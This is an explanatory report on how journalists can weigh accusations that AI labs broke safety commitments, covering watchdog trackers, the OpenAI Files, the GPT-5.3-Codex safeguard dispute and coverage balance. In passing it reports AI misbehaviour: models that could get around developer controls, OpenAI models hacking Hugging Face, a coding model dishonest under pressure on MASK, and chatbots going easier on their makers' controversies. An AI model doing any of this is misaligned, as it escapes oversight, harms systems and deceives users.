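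OpenAI confirmed part of the Wall Street Journal's story on the record. A spokesperson said an investigation had found that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company said it had "parted ways" with them, which many headlines reported as "fired". The detail about an outside safety group came from the Journal. The newspaper at first named nobody and later added three names, citing unnamed sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

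OpenAI did not say what the information was, and the early coverage carried no statement from the researchers, so readers had almost nothing but the employer's account of the dispute. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that David Robinson's resignation became public two days later, but that TechCrunch reported no connection between the two events.

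How to judge this case depends on the missing details. Most employers would have dismissed the researchers for passing on trade secrets that had nothing to do with danger, and even the protections proposed in the 2024 open letter would not have covered them. Their case would be much closer to the kind the letter's signatories wanted companies to protect if they gave an independent group evidence of a serious risk after OpenAI had ignored their warnings.

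## How far can reporters rely on watchdog trackers and dossiers?

Few reporters have a source inside an AI lab or the time to reread every lab's policies each week, so many rely on outside groups that do the reading for them. Some run watchdog trackers, which are public records of labs' commitments, policy changes or compliance. Others compile dossiers of published material about a company. Both are good for finding documents but much weaker for confirming a story, because they may draw on the same press reports the journalist wants to confirm, and most of their makers are campaigning for the labs to change.

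### Trackers on small budgets

The Midas Project, which noticed Anthropic's missing web page in 2025, launched in June 2024. It said it would use "public advocacy" to push AI companies toward stronger self-governance, and its first target was Cognition, a startup that makes coding agents. In an early funding appeal, its founder, Tyler Johnston, wrote that he was the only full-time employee. The group had about $50,000 in cash and pending grants, and its largest institutional grant had been $31,000. Johnston admitted that the group did not have a strong record of getting companies to change.

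The Midas Project refuses money from the companies it monitors and from their leaders, but it still has a conflict of interest because it benefits when an edit looks like a scandal. Johnston wrote that campaigns like his need a "critical mass before companies take the reputational threat seriously".

The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard covers both changes to safety policies and violations of them, according to the group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Reporters should treat the two differently. In a 2026 post quoted in *AI #177 Part 1*, for example, the group said that xAI's new framework had dropped both of its numerical limits on acceptable risk. Reporters can check that claim by comparing the old and new versions. To call something a violation, they must also judge what the old wording required the company to do.

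The group's Seoul Commitment Tracker consists mostly of such judgements. It graded the 16 companies that had promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks by 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025) announced that six had earned an F, that Anthropic's B- was the top grade, and that ten companies had "failed to publicly fulfill every component" of the promise. Those ten would include any company that published a framework but left out one element, though a hurried reader could think that all ten did nothing.

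An outside list helps separate the two groups. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, names twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025. The list includes Meta and xAI, which the Midas Project had singled out as falling short, but not Samsung or Mistral, which also signed at Seoul.

The tracker's findings also spread in ways that could make them look better supported than they were. The website Journal of Cyber Policy ran the group's press release in full under a news-style headline. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, then cited the tracker in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. A reporter who found all three sources would still have only one small group's assessment.

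Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch as an unfunded project of his own. He listed actions that labs could take to prevent a catastrophe, collected public information on what they were doing, and scored the labs. No company got more than 14% for preparing to prevent catastrophic misuse through its developer interface, or more than 5% for preparing to protect its models from the best hackers. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so his scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety framework.

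### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes a larger scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), twice a year. For the fourth edition, in July 2026, seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators collected up to 3 June. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the evidence. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential. Readers can check the evidence, but they can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

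The letter grades and rankings make some small differences look large. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, just short of the 2.3 for a C+. xAI fell from a D to an F with 0.65, just short of the 0.7 for a D-. Z.ai finished ahead of Alibaba Cloud by 0.01. Reporters can rely more on the gap between Anthropic, at 2.66, and Mistral, at 0.33.

The reviewers graded companies partly on openness. The institute sent the companies a survey, and the five that completed it (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) took the top five places. One indicator was whether a company took part in the survey. Another was whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, which measures a company's opinions more than its precautions. The ranking could still be right, since a company that takes safety seriously may also be more willing to answer questions about it. But a company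 can also get a bad grade because it didn't disclose its safety work.

The Future of Life Institute wants the Index to influence the companies, and says in a summary that it aims to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Some reviewers are also active critics of the labs. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation and whose lawyer has accused OpenAI of ignoring its own framework. Stuart Russell testified for Musk against OpenAI. Their expertise is a good reason to take the grades seriously, but a reporter who already quotes either of them shouldn't count the Index as a wholly separate source.

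The Index's reviewers also used news reporting as evidence, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The retreat in that headline included Anthropic's and OpenAI's weaker promises to pause, which reporters had covered months earlier. The panel's opinion of the changes was new, but the companies' own frameworks were still the best evidence that the changes had happened.

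An academic study gives the low grades some independent support. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) found that a company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score only 51%, though that is almost triple the median score.

### The OpenAI Files

On 18 June 2025 the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, another nonprofit, published "The OpenAI Files", a dossier of more than 50 pages. The Verge reported in *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* that Johnston had collected public information about OpenAI for about a year and spent a month writing it up.

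The dossier's publishers made it sound more like original reporting than it was. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) called it an "investigative report" with over 200 sources, including "testimonies from dozens of ex-employees". Those testimonies could have come from the open letters, social media posts and legal complaints that the dossier drew on, though the wording suggests dozens of new interviews. TechCrunch more accurately called the Files an "archival project", in a report that also appears as NASCUS's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ Push for Oversight in the Race to AGI*.

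The company filings and legal complaints in the dossier are the most useful to a reporter, who can open and cite the originals. The press reports need more care because they can lead to circular sourcing, in which a claim seems to have several independent sources but they all go back to one.

Fortune's coverage shows how this can happen. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, told readers that news outlets had already published much of the material. But the headline promised something new, and the article then repeated several old criticisms of Altman and OpenAI:

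| Criticism in Fortune's article | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Mira Murati wasn't comfortable with Altman leading OpenAI to AGI | An Atlantic article by Karen Hao |
| Ilya Sutskever didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button" | The same article |
| Dario and Daniela Amodei described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" | Hao's book *Empire of AI* |
| Jan Leike said safety had come second to "shiny products" | Leike's own post of May 2024 |

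The table quotes five critics, but the quotations come from only two places, Hao's reporting and Leike's post. Hao may well have had several good sources for each quotation, but neither the dossier nor Fortune's article about it adds evidence that Murati said those words. For further evidence, a reporter would need another witness or a document, such as the sworn testimony Murati gave a year later.

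Other outlets dropped Nolan's caveat. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI files reveal profit shift, leadership concerns, and safety failures* presented the dossier as the product of a "year-long investigation" that "reveals troubling insights". A reader who remembered Leike's 2024 complaint could think that investigators had now confirmed it.

The dossier's makers were also advocates. While OpenAI was trying to restructure, they called for it to keep its limits on investors' profits and accept stronger oversight. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the research showed that Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members". It is well established that several directors and executives distrusted Altman, but collecting their accounts doesn't prove that each account is correct. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

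### Did OpenAI skip safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex?

The Midas Project's best-known accusation of 2026 is easier to check because the main documents are public. In February, the group complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the safeguards against misalignment (a model working against its developers) that the company's Preparedness Framework required. It alleged that OpenAI had therefore broken California's SB 53.

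The dispute is over a few lines in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025):

| Part of the framework | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cybersecurity risk | "Require" safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" |
| Description of that risk | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could get around OpenAI's controls might undermine its handling of all other risks |
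| Separate entry on long-range autonomy | If a model is High or Critical in any tracked category, require a report on safeguards against misalignment |

Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The watchdog relied on the first line, which doesn't mention autonomy, while OpenAI relied on the second. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had "recently realized" its wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities.

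The watchdog's reading is the more natural one. OpenAI made the safeguard conditional on large-scale internal deployment and could have added autonomy as a condition too. But OpenAI's reading isn't absurd, because the framework's only stated reason for guarding against misalignment in this category is the combination with autonomy. In April 2025, long before anyone had a stake in this dispute, AI Lab Watch's author wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that a High cybersecurity rating "probably" triggered the misalignment safeguards.

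OpenAI's critics have a stronger argument, which holds even if OpenAI is right about the wording. The company said it had no evidence that the model had long-range autonomy, but admitted that it had no robust test for it and was relying on substitutes. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, thezvi pointed out that OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out. By the same standard, it should have assumed that the model had long-range autonomy too. OpenAI told Fortune that its Safety Advisory Group and other internal experts had confirmed the results of the substitute tests.

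OpenAI did monitor its staff's use of the model after the fact, but it wrote in the system card that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a formal report on the safeguards. So the company came close to conceding that it lacked the protections, and the dispute is over whether it had promised them.

In this dispute, the watchdog relied on a rule about large-scale use inside OpenAI, not sales to customers. OpenAI could have launched the model publicly without breaking that rule if it had kept its own use small. Much of the coverage is easy to misread because it describes the dispute as being about the model's release.

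Months before the accusation, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) had argued that the framework didn't guarantee any safety practice. OpenAI calls the relevant column of its table "safeguard guidelines". If a lab's framework commits it to very little, the lab can't easily break it, and a watchdog may be accusing the company of breaking a promise that was weaker than it sounded.

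### How the accusation travelled

Nolan (2026) reported the allegation on 10 February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Fortune changed the headline that day to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim, and moved the company's denial higher in the story. The correction was worthwhile because no court or official had found a violation, and many people read only the headline and the opening.

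In July, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Nolan wrote that "safety experts claimed" in February that OpenAI had failed to implement the safeguards. The February article attributed the accusation mainly to the Midas Project, with support from Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin. Calvin and Johnston also appeared in the July article, where Fortune misspelled Johnston's name as "Johnson". A reader who saw only the July article could easily have thought that a broader group of experts had made the original claim.

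The hack was new evidence of long-range autonomy, but it involved different models, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had that capability five months earlier. OpenAI was more cautious with its next model, Astra, and paused some internal work on it until stronger security controls were ready, according to Fortune (2026).

The Midas Project wanted to embarrass OpenAI, and Johnston called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" for the company. But readers don't have to trust his motives, because they can compare the framework with the system card themselves. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI testing lead, also investigated and found the company's explanation unconvincing, according to thezvi. Adler's experience gives his view weight, although he and the watchdog were interpreting the same text.

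In the coverage so far, no official has settled the question. California's attorney general's office told Fortune in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and the July article mentioned no finding.

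## What evidence is enough to say that a lab broke a commitment?

When no court or regulator has ruled on a dispute, as with GPT-5.3-Codex, reporters must decide how strongly to word the accusation. They can fairly write that a lab "broke" a commitment if they know exactly what the lab promised, what it did, that the promise was in force at the time and had a measure and a deadline, and that the lab has no good answer. None of five well-known cases, including the compute pledge, meets all these conditions, though most support a milder claim.

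### A test in five parts

| What to establish | What would establish it | Fair wording if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | The original document, with its footnotes and definitions | The lab "changed" what it does |
| In force | A dated copy showing that the promise still applied when the lab acted | The lab "withdrew" the commitment |
| Measure and deadline | An amount or action, and a date that has passed | The lab "has not yet met" the commitment, or a plain description of what it did |
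| Conduct | Records, or people who saw what happened | The lab "is accused of breaking" the commitment, with the accuser's name |
| Company's answer | A reply that leaves the case standing | "Is accused of breaking" if the lab has a plausible defence; "did not meet" if it admits the shortfall and has a reasonable excuse |

"Broke" and "did not meet" both describe an unmet commitment, but "broke" also suggests that the company could have kept its word and chose not to. For example, Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late. That lapse meets every part of the test, but "did not meet" is still the better wording because the delay was short and the company disclosed it itself.

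One of the clearest unmet commitments is also one of the most trivial. A lab can miss a precise deadline by three days, but it can hardly break a promise to test "rigorously". Reporters can partly make up for this by covering the vagueness itself, drawing on the study of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework by Coggins and colleagues.

A critic could also object that the test lets companies off on technicalities, because most people judge a promise by what it led them to expect. Leike said the compute pledge helped OpenAI keep its staff, who presumably expected the chips to go to their own team, and before 2027. Reporters can fairly make this complaint, but it concerns what OpenAI let its employees believe, so they need evidence of what managers told employees as well as the published text.

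### The test applied to five cases

| Case | Fair wording | Weakest link in the case for "broke" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute pledge | OpenAI gave the Superalignment team far less than 20%, then "withdrew" the original pledge by widening it | Exact text: OpenAI may have promised the compute to a research problem, not to one team |
| GPT-4o testing | OpenAI tested the model for catastrophic risks in about a week | Measure and deadline: OpenAI had not promised a minimum length |
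| Military-use edit | OpenAI "withdrew" its ban | In force: OpenAI deleted the ban before it made its known military deals |
| RSP version 3.0 | Anthropic "withdrew" its general promise to pause | Conduct: nobody has shown that Anthropic kept going when the old rule required it to stop |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI "is accused of breaking" its safety framework | Exact text: two passages in the framework support different readings |

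The compute pledge comes closest to justifying "broke". The word is fair if OpenAI promised the compute to the team it closed, but premature if the promise covered alignment work by anyone. Farrow and Marantz wrote in the New Yorker that the commitment "evaporated". That word works under either reading, but it obscures that people at OpenAI decided how to divide the chips.

More witnesses to GPT-4o's week of testing wouldn't help show that the lab broke a commitment, because the missing evidence is a promise about how long the tests should last.

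The case against a lab that "is accused of breaking" a commitment can be fairly strong, as it is with GPT-5.3-Codex. A ruling on a few lines of text would probably settle that dispute.

The New Yorker accurately wrote that Anthropic "weakened" its pledge, but it mentioned in the same sentence that Anthropic was securing $30 billion in new funding at the time. A reader could easily take the money as the reason, though the timing is the only evidence for that in the sentence.

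### Which kinds of evidence count for most

For most accusations against a lab, the evidence ranks roughly like this, from strongest to weakest:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | What the lab promised, and when the wording changed | Whether the lab did what it promised |
| Internal document | What someone at the lab wrote or decided at the time | That the document is complete, or that its author was right |
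| Sworn testimony | What a named person will say at the risk of prosecution | Anything the witness didn't see or remembers wrongly |
| Several independent insiders | That an event happened, even if nobody wrote it down | An exact figure or a motive, unless the sources had direct access to it |
| One insider | What that person saw, if the newsroom has good reason to trust them | How the whole company behaved |
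| Silence | That the company didn't answer | That the accusation is true |

The order of this list can change with the claim. A company's public text is the best evidence of what it promised, but it doesn't show what share of the chips a team received. An internal budget record would be the best evidence for that. If a lab promised to publish a safety report by a certain date and didn't, the missing report is enough to show that it broke the commitment.

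Even an official record can be wrong. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of Anthropic's RSP, was once on OpenAI's board and objected to its plan to create a for-profit company. According to notes from the time, he voted against it, but the minutes record an abstention. Farrow and Marantz reported both versions, along with OpenAI's statement that several employees remembered him abstaining. A reporter who relied only on the minutes might have gotten his vote wrong.

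One file can also contain evidence of varying quality. Sutskever's memos combined Slack messages and personnel documents with his own explanations. Jason Kwon's "confused" message is direct evidence of what Kwon thought. Sutskever's account of what Altman had told Murati is weaker evidence because he was describing a conversation between two other people.

Newsrooms make it hard to publish a story that depends on one unnamed person. The Washington Post prefers two independent sources with first-hand knowledge, according to the copy of its policy on the Accountable Journalism website. It sometimes accepts a document as the second source, and its executive editor joins the discussion before it relies on a single source. iMediaEthics' *New Anonymous Source Policy at New York Times to help protect 'Integrity'* reported that in 2016 the New York Times began requiring one of three top editors to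 approve stories that "hinge on a central fact" from an unnamed source.

AP makes an exception to its two-source rule for an authoritative person who is in a position to know and gives information so detailed that its accuracy is not in question. The exception is risky when a newsroom is in a hurry. In 2022 AP fired a reporter over an erroneous story about a missile strike in Poland. On the day the story ran, staff had briefly discussed in internal messages whether they needed a second source, according to an article on Middle Tennessee State University's website.

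### Why six colleagues are not six independent sources

Two sources are independent if they learned something separately, so that a mistake by one doesn't make the other wrong too. Nieman Reports' *How Journalists Use Sources* describes a conference where someone in the audience called the idea of an independent source "an oxymoron", and it's true that nearly everyone who talks to a reporter has some interest in the story. But people with an interest can still have seen different things for themselves.

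Agreement among several people is much stronger evidence if each of them found out separately. Suppose six people each have a one-in-five chance of being wrong about whether their team received its chips. If they all found out separately, the chance that all six are wrong is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000. If they all heard it from the same manager, who also has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, the chance is still one in five.

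Colleagues' accounts are only partly independent, and how independent they are depends on the claim. Six researchers on OpenAI's Superalignment team could each have had a different request for chips refused, and each would be a good witness to their own refusal. But all six may have relied on one figure from one meeting for the team's share of the company's compute. They also had the same reason to be angry with OpenAI, and colleagues who discuss a grievance often end up telling it the same way. One of Fortune's sources disagreed with the others about when the shortage began, which is mildly reassuring because people who had agreed on a story would probably have agreed on that too.

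The best extra source is someone outside the group, such as an employee who allocated the chips or worked on a product that received them. Someone who disagrees with the critics is also valuable. For example, the GPT-4o story is convincing about the length of the tests because the employee who confirmed it thought a week was enough.

Documents and witnesses can also share a source. Murati gave Sutskever material for his memos, so a reporter who cites the memos, an interview with Murati and her testimony in Musk's lawsuit may be relying on Murati alone for some points.

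Many people can also repeat a claim that none of them knows to be true. In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow said that prominent executives had passed on a damaging rumour about Altman's private life as something everybody knew. He spent months looking into such claims and found no corroboration. He also said that Elon Musk and his associates seemed to be pushing dossiers against Altman, and that the claims in them amounted to nothing when he examined them.

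Readers can judge whether sources are independent only if the story describes them. In The Trust Project's *British Broadcasting Corporation*, the BBC says it must tell its audience what it can about unnamed people it quotes, especially those making serious allegations, without misleading anyone. AP asks for the source's motive where it is relevant. Reuters' *Standards & Values* tells journalists to weigh a source's track record, position and motive, and never to write "sources" when they have only one. In a story about a closed team, saying how many of the sources had belonged to it would help readers, though in a team of 25 even that could help the company identify them.

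### How the New Yorker checked its story about Altman

Farrow and Marantz spent 18 months investigating and interviewed more than 100 people with first-hand knowledge of how Altman does business. Farrow told The Verge that the number was well over 100 and that they had decided to understate it. They also talked to Altman more than a dozen times.

The long schedule improved the evidence. Farrow said that people were very wary of going on the record at first, but that many were speaking openly by the end. A reporter on a daily deadline would have had to publish much of the same material without names, or leave it out.

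The two reporters reviewed Sutskever's memos, which drew on about 70 pages of messages and personnel documents. They also obtained more than 200 pages related to Dario Amodei, including his private notes about OpenAI. Sutskever and Amodei now run companies that compete with OpenAI. Notes written at the time are usually better evidence than memories, but Amodei began one remark about Altman with "In retrospect", so he evidently wrote at least part of his notes after the events.

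Farrow and Marantz printed Altman's and OpenAI's replies next to the claims they answered, often in brackets. The replies differ a good deal in strength. OpenAI backed its account of Karnofsky's vote with the minutes. Altman denied some claims outright and said only that he didn't remember others, including Amodei's account of a confrontation in 2019. In that account, Altman denied that a contract with Microsoft contained a certain provision until Amodei read it aloud. Farrow and Marantz wrote that Altman "doesn't remember this", and thezvi corrected the wording to say that he claims not to remember. The correction is right, since reporters can only know what Altman says he remembers.

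Reuters tells its journalists to try to disprove their stories as well as prove them. Farrow appears to have done some of this with Altman's help. Farrow said he leaned toward leaving out a point, even if it was true, when Altman argued convincingly that it would be sensationalist. This probably made the article fairer, though readers can't judge what he omitted.

The article also shows why a false statement is easier to prove than a lie. After OpenAI's board fired and then rehired Altman, the law firm WilmerHale investigated and gave its findings only in oral briefings. Altman told the reporters he believed that every director who joined after his return had been briefed. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". That person could know that some directors had not been briefed, but would need more evidence to know that Altman was aware of it. Farrow acknowledged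 in the interview that Altman may have been misinformed.

Farrow and Marantz wrote that neither Sutskever's nor Amodei's documents contained "a smoking gun". In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said they had found an accumulation of small, detailed patterns of behaviour. Farrow added that most of their sources felt they couldn't rely on what Altman told them. That shows widespread distrust, but it is much weaker evidence that Altman was dishonest in any one incident, because a person with a reputation for dishonesty may still have told the truth on a particular day.

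Other outlets can easily lose this distinction when they summarise the article. Farrow and Marantz wrote that some directors took Sutskever's memos as "a confirmation of what they had already come to believe". Semafor wrote in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) that the directors saw the documents as "proof". According to the original article, these directors had made up their minds before they saw the memos, which is a reason to give their reaction less weight.

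In the New Yorker, Farrow and Marantz went further than their evidence on at least one commitment. OpenAI's 2018 Charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. In June 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that "the takeoff has started", and they called this "arguably" the moment for OpenAI to begin working with other companies. But Altman was writing about the progress of AI in general, and the promise applies only when another project is close to building AGI first, so his post doesn't show that OpenAI broke it. People familiar with OpenAI's governing documents also told the reporters that the company had diluted the Charter until it meant nothing. If the documents confirm that, OpenAI withdrew the commitment.

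## Does the coverage treat the labs evenly?

The compute pledge, the GPT-4o tests, the deleted ban on military uses and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex are all stories about OpenAI. Its fame and the number of insiders who talk to reporters could explain much of the criticism it receives, though worse conduct may also be a reason. Some clearer lapses, at xAI and at several companies that never published a promised safety framework, seem to have received far less attention.

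| Lab | Main stories | Usual source | Usual tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compute, hurried tests, exit agreements, departures | Insiders, leaked documents, testimony | A company that puts products before safety |
| Anthropic | Weaker promise to pause, Coxon's resignation | Its own policies, named staff | A careful company giving in to competition |
| Google DeepMind | Late model card, dropped pledge on weapons | Public web pages | A promise broken or quietly dropped |
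| xAI | Late framework, missing safety report, Grok's offensive output | Watchdogs, public posts | Elon Musk contradicting himself |
| Meta | Weak framework | Scorecards | One name in a list |
| Chinese labs | Frameworks never published | Academic studies, trackers | Brief and factual |

The tones are a rough summary of headlines, but the differences can be clear even in one reporter's work. When Google released a model without a safety report, the headline on Nolan and Kahn's story contrasted the release with the company's promises to governments. Three months later, the headline on Nolan (2025), *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted xAI's release with Musk's remark that AI was more "dangerous than nukes". Both headlines are fair. xAI never signed the White House commitments, which may be why Musk's opinions were an easier standard to use.

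Coverage also focused on Musk when he testified against OpenAI in 2026. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* pointed out that Grok's racist messages and sexual images had not yet come up in court that week. When asked about OpenAI's "safety card", Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?", although his company xAI calls its own safety documents model cards.

For years, Anthropic drew less criticism than OpenAI. In September 2026, Nolan wrote in Fortune that Anthropic "has largely avoided these rebukes", meaning resignations with public warnings of catastrophe, and that most of the public criticism had been aimed at OpenAI. Coxon's resignation, which prompted the remark, was the exception. Anthropic had also drawn criticism that February, when its weaker promise to pause made headlines.

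### Counting the stories

No published study seems to compare how many stories about broken safety promises each company gets. The closest available figures cover AI news in general. Carma, a media-monitoring firm, analyzed 12,000 articles and summarized the results in *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*. OpenAI got 22% of company-level coverage in 2025 and Anthropic got 4%. Among AI leaders, Sam Altman got a third of the coverage, Elon Musk 27% and Anthropic's Dario Amodei 4%.

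In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gathered two years of items about AI companies, up to April 2026, from the New York Times and Hacker News, a site where users vote on technology links. An AI model rated each item from 0 to 10 for how much it could hurt the company's reputation. OpenAI's 775 items averaged 3.7, about the same as Google's 3.9 and well below xAI's 6.0. On this evidence, OpenAI gets a lot of coverage, but it isn't unusually harsh.

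These ratings are rough. The New York Times tags in the search covered Google and Meta as whole companies, so some items may have nothing to do with AI. The model rated headlines and summaries, not full articles. Finke and Casper were choosing stories for an experiment on chatbots. The experiment found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI went easier on their own makers' controversies. The effect was about four times as large for xAI as for OpenAI, so a reporter who researches xAI with Grok should check its answers against other sources.

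Other studies of AI news measure something else:

- Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of New York Times articles from early 2024 worked in commercial technology. Barakat also saw a hero-and-villain pattern in how the paper wrote about Anthropic and OpenAI, but did not count how often it appeared.
- *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) found that 15 of the 20 most-mentioned names related to big technology companies.
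- *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American coverage of AI is especially cautionary, largely because North American news is more negative in general. Some of the harshness toward American labs may therefore be a habit of the press that covers them.

### Scoring the labs by one standard

Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments is a useful check on the news coverage because every company in it had made broadly the same promises. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Meta 20. The top three are so close that a few different scoring decisions could have changed their order.

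*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* includes xAI, which the White House study does not. Researchers at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored 12 safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave more credit for commitments worded "we will" than for those worded "we may consider".

| Lab | White House commitments | Safety framework | News items | Average risk to reputation |
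|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 775 | 3.7 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 405 | 2.9 |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 755 | 3.9 |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 419 | 5.0 |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 99 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | None published | 99 | 2.5 |

OpenAI, the lab with the most critical stories about its safety promises, thus comes first in one study and a close second in the other. Both studies score what companies publish, and OpenAI publishes a lot, which helps explain its high scores. In the White House study, OpenAI did not get the point for "empowering trust and safety teams", the indicator closest to the stories about its disbanded teams. But Anthropic, Meta and 11 other companies didn't get it either, and only Google and the startup Inflection did.

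Wang and colleagues scored companies generously in places. They gave credit for a constructive step even if a company's other conduct contradicted it, and many companies met the indicators on marking AI-generated sound and images because they made no models that generate either. Their paper also has two averages for protecting model weights, 17% and 22.9%, because Palantir is among the companies with zero in the text but has 100% in the table of scores. The scores predate most of the disputes over late safety reports and rewritten frameworks.

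### Why OpenAI gets most of the criticism

These scores and the AI Safety Index, which placed OpenAI in its top three, don't support the simplest explanation for the difference in coverage, that OpenAI behaved worse than other labs. They can't rule it out either, because the most damaging stories about OpenAI concern things it did not publish.

The type of source is a better clue. The big stories about refused compute and hurried tests are all about OpenAI, and they depended on insiders. Stories that anyone can check on a website involve more labs. Google and OpenAI each took 22 days to publish a safety report, xAI launched Grok 4 without one, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all removed promises from a web page or policy. If OpenAI behaved worse overall, it would probably stand out in both kinds of story.

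In February 2026, for example, Google had a dispute much like the one over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Under its framework, Google should run new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. According to the Midas Project, an upgraded Deep Think scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations still applied, then added that it had done additional ones. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and the Midas Project suspected that Deep Think had already been running on that model. The Midas Project made its accusations against Google and OpenAI in the same period, but the one against OpenAI became much better known.

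OpenAI has had unusually many critics with inside knowledge. Most of the people who signed the 2024 letter on the right to warn came from OpenAI, and the boardroom fight and Musk's lawsuit produced memos and testimony. Former OpenAI staff also lead some of the criticism of xAI. Wired reported that Steven Adler and Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser, co-founded one of the groups behind a letter about xAI's safety record, written as xAI's new owner, SpaceX, prepared to go public. But people often speak out because something at work made them angry, so having many critics may itself be a sign of worse conduct.

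OpenAI gets more of these stories than DeepSeek partly because it has made more promises, but that doesn't explain why it gets more than Anthropic. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks scored within a percentage point of each other, and the Midas Project called Anthropic's old policy the strongest safety commitment any leading AI company had made.

Reader interest alone could produce a large gap in coverage. If safety stories were split between the labs in the same proportion as all AI news in Carma's figures, there would be more than five about OpenAI for every one about Anthropic, even if editors treated the two labs identically.

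A researcher could separate these explanations by collecting several years of safety stories and recording the company, the type of source and the promise at issue in each. Dividing each lab's total by its overall coverage would remove most of the effect of reader interest. Counting only stories based on public documents would remove most of the effect of insiders, and dividing by the number of checkable promises would adjust for some labs promising more. If OpenAI still stood out, the most likely reason would be worse conduct. Confirming that would require the same internal records from every lab, such as how long each model spent in testing.

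### xAI's late framework

xAI promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework by the summit in France in February 2025. That month it published a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, according to the Midas Project. It then missed its own deadline of 10 May for the final version, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported on the watchdog's word.

The finished framework is dated 20 August, 102 days after that deadline. In it, xAI (2025) set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. SaferAI's researchers noted that xAI had also removed capability thresholds from the draft, and that Grok 4 had exceeded the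 draft's thresholds for hacking.

About a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a MASK score of 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. The AI Lab Watch post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that the rule had no exception for particular uses, and the framework's text confirms this. xAI's best defence is the framework's introduction, which says only that the company "may utilize" the thresholds.

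This case comes closer to justifying the word "broke" than any of the better-known OpenAI cases. The limit was numerical and only days old, and xAI's answer relied on an unwritten exception. The case may not have mattered much for safety, though. According to the same post, the limits were nearly meaningless, and MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe.

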